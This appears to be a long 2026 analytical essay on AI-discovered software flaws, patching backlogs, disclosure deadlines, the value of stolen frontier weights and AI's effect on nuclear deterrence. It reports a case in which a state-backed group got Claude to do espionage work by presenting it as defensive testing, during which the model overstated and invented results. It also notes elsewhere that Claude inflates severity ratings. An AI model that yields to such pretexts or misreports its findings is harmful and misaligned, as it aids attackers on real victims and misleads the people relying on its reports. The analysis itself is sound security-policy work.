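Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, while Anthropic's open-source scans found 5,500 between April and October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) explains that the partners' flaws were in their own systems. More than 33,000 of the combined total are rated high or critical. CNA reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the data come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

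It is less clear how many of these flaws the partners have fixed. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches. Dividing that by 129,000 gives 7 per cent, which would be worse than the volunteers' record, but it isn't a reliable repair rate. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the survey data come from 33 reports, and the partners sorted their findings in different ways. Their answers were also incomplete, so the partners that counted their patches may not be the ones that found the most flaws. One patch can also repair several flaws.

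Companies are likely to fix flaws faster than volunteers because their engineers can check and repair their own code without waiting for an outside report, and they can pay more people to help. In May Anthropic began offering Claude Security, a tool that searches a customer's code and suggests repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws. By the same date, maintainers had fixed only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had found in open-source software. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually require volunteers and a formal private reporting process.

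Some companies can also install their own fixes. Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for other companies, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Where Cloudflare runs the affected software itself, it can protect its customers without asking them to do anything. wolfSSL, an open-source program that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections, is in a much worse position. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine and impersonate a bank. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, but many device makers and owners still have to install the new version.

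Customers of large software companies now have more patches to install. By May, Palo Alto Networks had issued a release with over five times its usual number, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expected the number of patches in its releases to "continue trending larger for some time". These reports, from Anthropic's account of the project, suggest that well-staffed companies are repairing much more than they used to. But the extra patches also mean more work for hospitals and power companies, which have to test each one before installing it.

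### What the critics dispute

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, has followed Glasswing since its launch and thinks Anthropic has exaggerated its results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with 217 fixes. The 217 figure comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with an entry for each flaw, while the dashboard counts 629 fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already noted this mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421.

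Between those two dates the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208, so Garrity's claim that repairs have almost stopped depends on which count is right. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the dashboard is probably more accurate. The ledger identifies a flaw only after its disclosure window closes, so it may also record fixes late. Garrity himself has traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws, to Anthropic's work. That is twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which also suggests that the ledger is incomplete.

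The percentages also depend on the denominator, and press accounts have mixed up the denominators. The 217 fixes are 0.6 per cent of all candidates and 3 per cent of the 7,349 entries in the ledger. Infosecurity Magazine gives the 0.6 per cent figure as less than 0.5 per cent. It also describes 4,866 reported flaws as almost 13 per cent of 5,276, when they are 92 per cent of that number and 13 per cent of all candidates.

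Maintainers have fixed 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, which is the fairest measure of their work because they can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. If every candidate flaw is real, they have fixed under 2 per cent of all the flaws the model can find. That figure is more relevant to an attacker with the model, who doesn't have to wait for Anthropic's reports.

Many candidates may not be distinct flaws that maintainers intend to fix. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of those they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed candidates include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic also gives priority to serious findings, so the reviewed candidates aren't a random sample.

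The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, were much less impressive. The project received reports from OSS Scanner, a free service that uses Anthropic's models to search open-source code and sends the findings to maintainers without human review. According to VulnCheck, the project rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and was still assessing nine. Of the 25 reports with a verdict, 24 per cent described a real flaw. An earlier search of curl with Mythos Preview reported five flaws, of which Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, confirmed one.

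Curl is an old program that many people have already examined closely, so the share of its candidate flaws that are real is probably lower than the average for open-source software. If 24 to 94 per cent of all 37,966 candidates are real, there are between 9,000 and 36,000 real flaws. The 629 fixes would then cover 2 to 7 per cent of them, so repairs are far behind even if curl is typical.

Claude also overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 92 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51 per cent that way. If the ratio is the same for the other flaws, Anthropic's counts of serious open-source flaws are nearly 80 per cent too high wherever they rely on Claude's ratings.

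Garrity's strongest evidence is that attackers seem to have used only two of the 442 flaws he traced to Anthropic. This is a good reason to doubt that Glasswing's findings have caused much harm so far, but it is weak evidence of what an attacker with the model could do, because Anthropic found and reported these flaws first and attackers have had little access to its strongest models. Help Net Security reports that in a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on multistage attacks, Anthropic's safeguards for ordinary customers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the looser safeguards for approved security testers, the model completed 34. Counts of known attacks may also miss a spy agency that uses an unknown flaw carefully.

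Garrity also complains that Anthropic offered little evidence for its claims at the launch. Anthropic has since partly answered this objection for open-source software with the ledger, where it commits to each finding in a form that outsiders can check after disclosure. Outsiders have no comparable list for the 129,000 flaws that partners reported.

### Shorter deadlines

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker in private and publish the details after a set period, whether or not a fix exists. This deadline gives the maker a reason to act. The period has usually been 90 days, but two prominent groups announced in November 2026 that they would shorten it.

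Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from 1 January 2027, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, will move more slowly, allowing 60 days from 2 February 2027 and 30 from January 2028, according to Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026). It applies the same deadline to every flaw because it holds that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it.

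Anthropic's main reason is that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. The 90-day deadline was based on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Models can now also help write fixes. In the illustration with 100 flaws, overlap between the flaws that the attacker and defenders found helped the defenders, because their fixes removed more of the attacker's flaws. But overlap also makes a flaw more dangerous until it is fixed.

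The public evidence for rediscovery is suggestive but limited. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate flaw reports as in 2023, though the total number of reports has presumably grown too. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's ledger labels an entry a duplicate when it matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so Garrity is wrong to treat the roughly 1,670 duplicates there as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws.

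A shorter deadline helps only if the software's makers can meet it, because publishing an unfixed flaw tells every attacker about it. Suppose attackers have a 20 per cent chance each month of finding a reported flaw. If every fix arrives on day 90, they find 49 per cent of the flaws before they are fixed. With a 30-day deadline, they find only 20 per cent before day 30, but then learn of every flaw that still has no fix. The shorter deadline gives attackers fewer unfixed flaws only if makers fix more than 64 per cent by day 30. If the monthly chance of rediscovery is 5 per cent, makers have to fix more than 90 per cent.

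A well-staffed company might manage that, but the volunteers who received Anthropic's reports are far from able to. Silvanovich writes that software companies feared a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws, pull engineers away from more serious ones reported by others, or lead some companies to stop trying. That is why Project Zero is phasing it in. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers to "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. ITPro also cites VulnCheck's count of 100,000 flaws in 2026 so far, more than double the total for 2025. Anthropic's work accounts for only about half a per cent of these.

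Anthropic's deadline is flexible in practice. The company will agree on longer periods for flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. By November it was also withholding details of serious flaws that had passed the old 90-day limit, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days instead of publishing them immediately.

Both groups have also cut the time they give users to install a fix before publishing the full details. Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45, and Project Zero has dropped its 30-day allowance entirely. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix so quickly that assuming no delay is reasonable, though imperfect. This is still an assumption, but it is supported by the fact that turning a Firefox patch into an attack with an open-weight model costs roughly $1,000. Ivan Milenkovic of the security firm Qualys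 says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that an organisation that installs patches once a month is now slower than disclosure.

### Whether models have crossed the threshold

In much volunteer-run open-source software, flaws can probably be found faster than maintainers fix them. The evidence is indirect, because attackers don't publish how many flaws they find. The best substitute is Anthropic's own search, which has produced 28 candidate flaws for every fix since May. Even if only a quarter are real, an attacker who searched as thoroughly would find about seven flaws for each one that maintainers fix. Most would be of little use alone, since an attacker often has to combine several, but a patient attacker could choose from thousands.

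Curl probably never crossed the threshold, because the models found so few flaws in it. Firefox may have crossed it only briefly, since Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws within weeks of finding them. Outsiders can't tell whether most commercial software has crossed it, because its makers rarely publish both the number of flaws they find and the number they fix.

Critical infrastructure is likely to remain past the threshold longest because its operators are slow to install fixes. Anthropic (2026) warned in October that many areas of technology are still dangerously exposed, and that states have spent years gaining footholds in these systems. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger because it sells security tools. But it also said that Glasswing, the project it founded, had not yet reduced the risk enough, which was less convenient to admit.

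More money may speed up repairs. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly for patching and partly for software designs that rule out whole classes of attack. A person still has to review and approve each patch from Anthropic's scans, so the credits won't remove the shortage of reviewers.

In the worked example, defences were ready nine months after the model crossed the threshold. If Mythos Preview crossed the threshold for volunteer-run software in April 2026, the same nine months would end in January 2027. Nearly 4,500 reported flaws were still unfixed in November, so the defences for that software will almost certainly not be ready by then.

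## What a thief gains from a model with strong hacking ability

If volunteers take months to repair a piece of software, it stays vulnerable during that time to anyone with a model that can find its flaws. A state that stole the weights of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day of its restricted launch, would have been among the very few with such a model. The state's gain would have depended on how much better the model was than the alternatives and how long the state would otherwise have waited for a similar one.

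### What was new in April

According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in every major operating system and web browser. But finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds a clear advance only in exploitation. Epoch combined about 15 hacking tests, most of them tests of exploitation, into one score. Mythos Preview scored seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead.

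The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 per cent above. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

For a thief, a model's improved ability to exploit flaws probably matters more than its improved ability to find them. An attacker needs a working exploit to use a flaw, whereas a defender can repair the flaw without one.

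### How soon others caught up

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that kept most of its hacking ability from ordinary customers. A state that wanted that ability therefore still had to steal a model, build one or wait for somebody to publish one.

The strongest published candidate that summer was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July. Moonshot later published the weights, TechInformed reports. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs websites' code in Chrome. GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, scored 24 per cent. The leading American models did significantly better than K3.

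ExploitBench gives points for partial progress, and K3 earned its whole score that way. An attacker most wants to run their own code on the target. K3 did not achieve this for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it for 20 on average.

K3 did better at attacking a whole network. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation, it reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. It did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February, so K3 was about five months behind on this test.

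That matches the broader estimate in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts open-weight models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well as American models from February, but on simulated networks it did only as well as one from November 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer tests. It also warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, because none had done so yet.

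### How long the window would have been

These lags give a rough estimate of how long the thief's window lasts. Suppose a state copied Mythos Preview on 7 April and would otherwise have had to wait for an equally capable open-weight model. The absorption lag applies to both models, so it cancels out.

| Assumption about open-weight models | They match Mythos Preview | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Usual lag of 4 months | August 2026 | 4 months |
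| Usual lag of 7 months | November 2026 | 7 months |
| 4 months behind the old trend | March 2027 | 11 months |
| 7 months behind the old trend | June 2027 | 14 months |

In the last two rows, open-weight models stay on the trend from before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend, so open-weight models also have to make up those seven months.

Open-weight models will probably take roughly four to 11 months to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability, with the true figure probably somewhere in the middle. Four months is probably too short, since Kimi K3 was still far behind on exploitation after three. In December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, citing AISI, put the open-weight lag at four to six months and expected open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber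 range* (2026). Astra came out in September 2026, so that lag would end between January and March 2027. Open-weight models should match Mythos Preview, which is weaker than Astra, no later than that, so an estimate of 14 months is probably too long.

The estimate would be too long for China if Chinese companies have better models than they publish. Moonshot has admitted that this is true of hacking, an ability it deliberately held back in Kimi K3.1 Pro. The estimate would be too short for an intruder who copied the model before the announcement, when Anthropic's partners were already using it.

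The window also varies with the target. With the model's help, Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox by the end of April. A thief who needed a month to get the model working would have found most of those flaws already fixed in up-to-date copies of the browser. Most of the flaws reported in volunteer-run software were still unfixed in November, so the thief could have used the whole window there.

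Defence Matters reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, wants the American lead in AI to grow from about seven months to 18 or more, so that banks, hospitals and power grids can install AI-based defences first. But a thief could then use a stolen model for up to 18 months, unless those defences were ready sooner.

### Stealing in September instead

A thief who could steal from either company would have gained far more from Astra in September than from Mythos Preview in April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Astra took control of the network in every run it completed. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts, and a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model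 released in 2026 would pass the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The test was still easier than a real attack on a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network, and one of Windows' main protections was turned off. A router fault also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks it's possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British companies' networks on their own.

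### Weights compared with an account

A state can use an American model for hacking without stealing its weights. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude's coding agent for an espionage campaign, and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the group got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing, then had it do 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in attacks on about 30 organisations. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

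With the weights, the group could have trained away the refusals instead of inventing a cover story. Anthropic would not have seen the campaign and could not have stopped it.

An account can also stop working for reasons unrelated to the customer, while a stolen copy would keep running. In June 2026 the American government required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

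Open-weight models can also be run without supervision. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop the British and American institutes from using it to attack their test systems. A spy agency in 2026 could therefore download a weaker model and run it in private. It could rent a stronger one only under the developer's supervision, so it would have had to steal that model to run it in private.

Even then, the agency would have needed people to check the model's work. In the 2025 campaign, Claude overstated its findings and invented some results, so the group had to verify its results by hand.

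### Why a leading state might gain little

Intelligence agencies were finding and buying zero-days long before AI models could help. They keep the size of their stocks secret, so outsiders can't tell how much a stolen model would add. An agency that can already enter the networks it cares about most gains little from another way in.

Agencies also value stealth, and current models are poor at it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC reported in March 2026 that the models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In November Google similarly concluded that the AI tools used by criminals and suspected spies "trade stealth for velocity", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). A zero-day loses most of its value once defenders notice it in use, so a noisy model could waste flaws that a careful operator would have kept for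 years.

Attackers have also made little use of the AI-found flaws that VulnCheck has tracked. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI-run campaigns have relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and missing updates. They conclude that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound".

That conclusion looks too strong. The same article describes a July test with reduced safeguards in which OpenAI models found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. A hostile state with the weights could presumably have directed the models at targets it chose.

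### Scale and speed

An agency that already has zero-days can still be short of them. Suppose it finds one a month, and each lasts for ten operations on average before somebody notices and repairs the flaw. The agency can then carry out ten operations a month. If a stolen model raises the supply to five zero-days a month, it can carry out 50, which gives it enough to use some on minor targets.

A model also gives the agency more time to use flaws that are already public. Suppose a company installs each fix 14 days after its release, and a human team needs ten days to turn the fix into an attack. The team then has four days to use the attack. A model that does the same work in one day leaves 13 days, and it can work on many fixes at once.

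Attackers have begun to work this way. In November Google described a system of AI agents that worked out which flaws new software updates fixed, then attacked sites that hadn't installed them, without human help. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that the system's operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A state with Mythos Preview could have done the same to harder targets in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's partners were releasing far more fixes than usual.

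Attempts are also cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski report that by early 2026 a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65, though the best public models got only a little over halfway through. At that price 1,000 attempts cost £65,000, perhaps a year's pay for one skilled hacker. For a leading state, the main gain from the theft would be that the number of networks it can attack at once is no longer limited by how many specialists it has.

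### Weaker states and criminals

A state with few skilled hackers would gain more from the same copy, because the model would supply the skill it lacks. Such a state also has no AI companies that will soon catch up, so the stolen copy would give it an advantage until somebody publishes a comparable model. That could take much longer than 11 months if Chinese developers leave hacking ability out of the models they publish.

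Such a state would struggle to steal well-protected weights itself, however, because it lacks the hackers to do it. It is more likely to get a copy from an ally or through a leak. A theft by a leading state therefore matters more if that state shares the weights or lets them leak.

Criminal groups can already do a lot without stolen weights. In November the FBI warned that since at least August, criminals had been using ARTEX, a free tool that directs AI models through the stages of an attack. According to the FBI, it lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. A model like Mythos Preview would also let them break into better-maintained software. Criminals would worry less than spies about their attacks being noticed, because a gang that plans to demand a ransom will announce the break-in anyway.

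### Attacks up to December 2026

None of the AI-enabled attacks made public by early December 2026 is known to have involved stolen frontier weights. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 attacks since 2023 with stated or suspected AI use, 177 of them in 2026 up to 17 November. AI only assisted a person in 197 attacks and ran on its own in 25. The database counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from greater attention. It lists AI use as confirmed in only about half the cases.

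There is limited evidence that states use automated hacking tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. Google also found a China-linked group building its own automated attack tool, most likely for spying.

In late October, Mowshowitz wrote that there had been no major damage so far because security testers had carried out most of the important hacks. The situation worsened in November, when Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks involving AI agents. Four of them succeeded, and two of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). India's cybersecurity agency also warned of AI-assisted attacks that triggered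 unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026).

The most disruptive attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. On the fifth day, millions of claimants still couldn't use many of its online services, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The government had not said who was responsible. If the attackers used a model that anyone could download, then by the time of the attack, stealing Mythos Preview would have given a thief little or no head start in this kind of hacking.

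## Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

A state that breaks into its rival's power stations still has to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. This deterrence depends on the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If AI let one state take this ability away from another, that would be one of the most important capability thresholds, because the first state could then threaten the other with almost anything.

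In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to undermine nuclear deterrence. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or stop the surviving missiles in flight. Missile silos don't move, so the main difficulty in destroying the arsenal is finding submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles.

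### Why a few surviving weapons are enough

Nuclear weapons can protect a weak state from a much stronger one. James Fearon points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that North Korea has a tiny economy compared with those of its adversaries but is quite secure against invasion, because it could destroy some of the invader's cities. An attacker who destroys most of an arsenal therefore gains far less than one who destroys all of it.

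If an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines, it has only a 35 per cent chance of finding all ten, because the probabilities multiply. The 32-step hacking attack failed so often for the same reason. The table also shows the chance of success if the attacker has to find 100 mobile launchers as well.

| Chance of finding each weapon | All 10 submarines | All 10 submarines and 100 launchers |
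|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.001% |
| 99% | 90% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An attack on the submarines alone would probably fail at 90 per cent and probably succeed at 99 per cent. But a 10 per cent chance of failure is still an enormous risk, because Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

The chance of finding one submarine may not be independent of the chance of finding another, however. A new sensor might find every submarine on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth. The chance of finding each submarine would still be 90 per cent, but the chance of finding all ten would also be 90 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if detections were independent. When this sensor fails, all ten submarines survive, and the attacker may not know in advance that the defender has found a way to fool it. Detection can also get harder during the attack, because sinking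 the first submarine may warn the others.

Some strategists place less importance on the last few weapons. According to Winter-Levy, American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On this view, every improvement in finding weapons has some value, so the benefit grows gradually rather than appearing at a threshold. Most academic theorists reply that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States, so destroying the other nine tenths achieves little.

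### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining signals that are too faint to use alone, such as distant sounds, the small disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and wakes on the surface.

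In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes using satellites to search for submarines. A large fleet of radar satellites would look for wakes in any weather. Other satellites would fire laser pulses into the water, which can detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only under clear skies. Neither method can follow a submarine continuously, so underwater drones would have to take over once the satellites had found it.

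The defender can respond at each stage, for example by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China mostly keep their submarines near home, where they can protect them and interfere with foreign drones. Fearon relays a suggestion that states worried about their submarines being detected in the ocean could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior.

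The balance between hiding submarines and finding them has shifted before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even though the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, the American advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

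### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. AI is better suited to finding these trucks. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a model on.

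The attacker also has to hit a target that keeps moving. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Even if the attacker knows exactly where the launcher is when the missile is fired, by the time it arrives the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Hills and a lack of roads would make the real area smaller. A missile that arrives in ten minutes cuts the area to about 310 square kilometres. If the launcher drives twice as fast, the area quadruples.

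An attacker could avoid this problem by watching the launcher throughout and redirecting the missile in flight. That would require nearly continuous coverage by satellites or drones, and the defender could shoot down satellites in a crisis. The defender could also build decoy trucks, which are cheap and require no advanced AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that a state can do much of what it needs to protect its launchers without matching its rival's technology.

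The United States, Britain and France have no mobile launchers on land. A state that stole an American model to disarm the United States would have to neutralize American silos, bombers and submarines, and submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to target.

### Disrupting command and communications

An attacker may not have to destroy a country's nuclear weapons if it can stop the order to fire from reaching them. The American command system consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect launches, radars, command posts and radio links. AI might find software flaws in some of them, and Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command system.

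*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that nuclear weapons are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that transmit launch orders are more exposed. States can protect these systems by keeping them physically separate from other networks and by using several kinds of equipment, so that one flaw doesn't disable everything.

Fearon argues that even successfully disabling a command system only delays retaliation, so the attacker must also destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications return. The delay could still help an attacker who needs a few more hours to find submarines and launchers.

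Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead. Researchers disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

Fearon, and Goldstein and Salib, wrote before models such as Claude Mythos Preview showed how well AI could find and exploit unknown flaws. Their confidence in military software is therefore somewhat less reassuring, but this doesn't affect their points about physical separation or temporary effects. GPT-6 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network, but a company network has to be connected to its users in a way that many nuclear systems don't.

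### Stopping the missiles that survive

A missile defence has to detect a launch, track missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them, all in less than 30 minutes. AI could predict the missiles' paths more accurately and help tell warheads from decoys. Training a model to tell them apart takes reliable data on how the decoys appear in sensor readings, which the other side has a strong incentive to hide or falsify.

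Missile defence, like an attack on submarines, must succeed against every target, so the chance of complete success falls as the number of targets grows. Suppose one submarine escapes and fires 200 warheads, and the defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping them all is only 13 per cent, and two get through on average. Against five warheads, the same defence would stop them all 95 per cent of the time, so missile defence is much more useful after an attack that has destroyed nearly all of the opponent's warheads.

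Winter-Levy cites an estimate that an American missile defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. A state facing a perfect missile defence could also deliver its weapons by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, as smugglers already do with drugs.

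### The case that deterrence will hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI probably won't remove a major power's second-strike capability, mainly because an attacker would have to succeed on every route at nearly the same moment. The attacker can't rehearse this. A test against real submarines or a real command system might look like the start of a war, and the accuracy of a simulation is limited by what the attacker knows about secret systems.

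They also doubt that a leader would act on the capability. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe the system, then risk many American cities on its being right. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack.

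The main exception they allow is a period in which AI improves faster than threatened states adapt, which could happen if progress is extremely fast or a government is slow to respond. A better model for analysing existing intelligence is particularly worrying because rivals might not notice it, whereas they would notice thousands of new satellites.

If deterrence holds, the leader in AI won't be able to conquer its nuclear-armed rivals, but it may still win wars elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib expect it to do well in proxy wars, where neither side's survival is at stake and a nuclear threat isn't credible. They argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could probably still deter an invasion of its territory, but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

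### The case that cheap hardware could break it

Pimpale agrees that a disarming strike has been out of reach, but attributes this to cost rather than physical limits. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford the satellites, drones and tens of thousands of space-based interceptors that such a strike would need.

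His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of countering each weapon the other side adds relative to the cost of the weapon itself. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the defender gains a tenfold advantage. But if the missile releases nine convincing decoys along with its warhead, the defender needs ten interceptors, which together cost as much as the missile.

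The evidence for a tenfold saving is weak. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all that work at no cost, rockets would become only two to three times cheaper. For a tenfold saving, the remaining costs, which include materials, welding and assembly, would also have to fall by 70 to 80 per cent.

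Some components of a missile shield might become much cheaper. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are facing. They can cost over $100,000, although their parts may cost only a few thousand. Military products also carry extra costs for paperwork and for staff with security clearances. But these examples don't establish a tenfold saving on a whole missile shield.

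The advantage also has to last. If the rival's AI is about seven months behind, the rival should be able to cut its own costs about seven months later, and nobody can build a worldwide system of satellites and interceptors that quickly. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires a much larger lead than today's, which a country might get if AI greatly sped up AI research.

Pimpale also thinks leaders could become less reluctant to strike first. A missile accurate to within a few metres could destroy a silo with a small warhead, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. But that toll applies only to the target country, and only if the strike succeeds. Leaders would also have to consider what would happen to their own cities if it failed.

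### Science that moves faster than submarine fleets

In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) worry more about the pace of science. They imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, which would give the field a century's progress by 2040. America's twelve new Columbia-class submarines would then face sensors that their designers didn't expect until about 50 years after the last submarine had retired.

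Submarine fleets can't change at that speed. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. (Pruet is an author of both papers, so they aren't independent of each other.)

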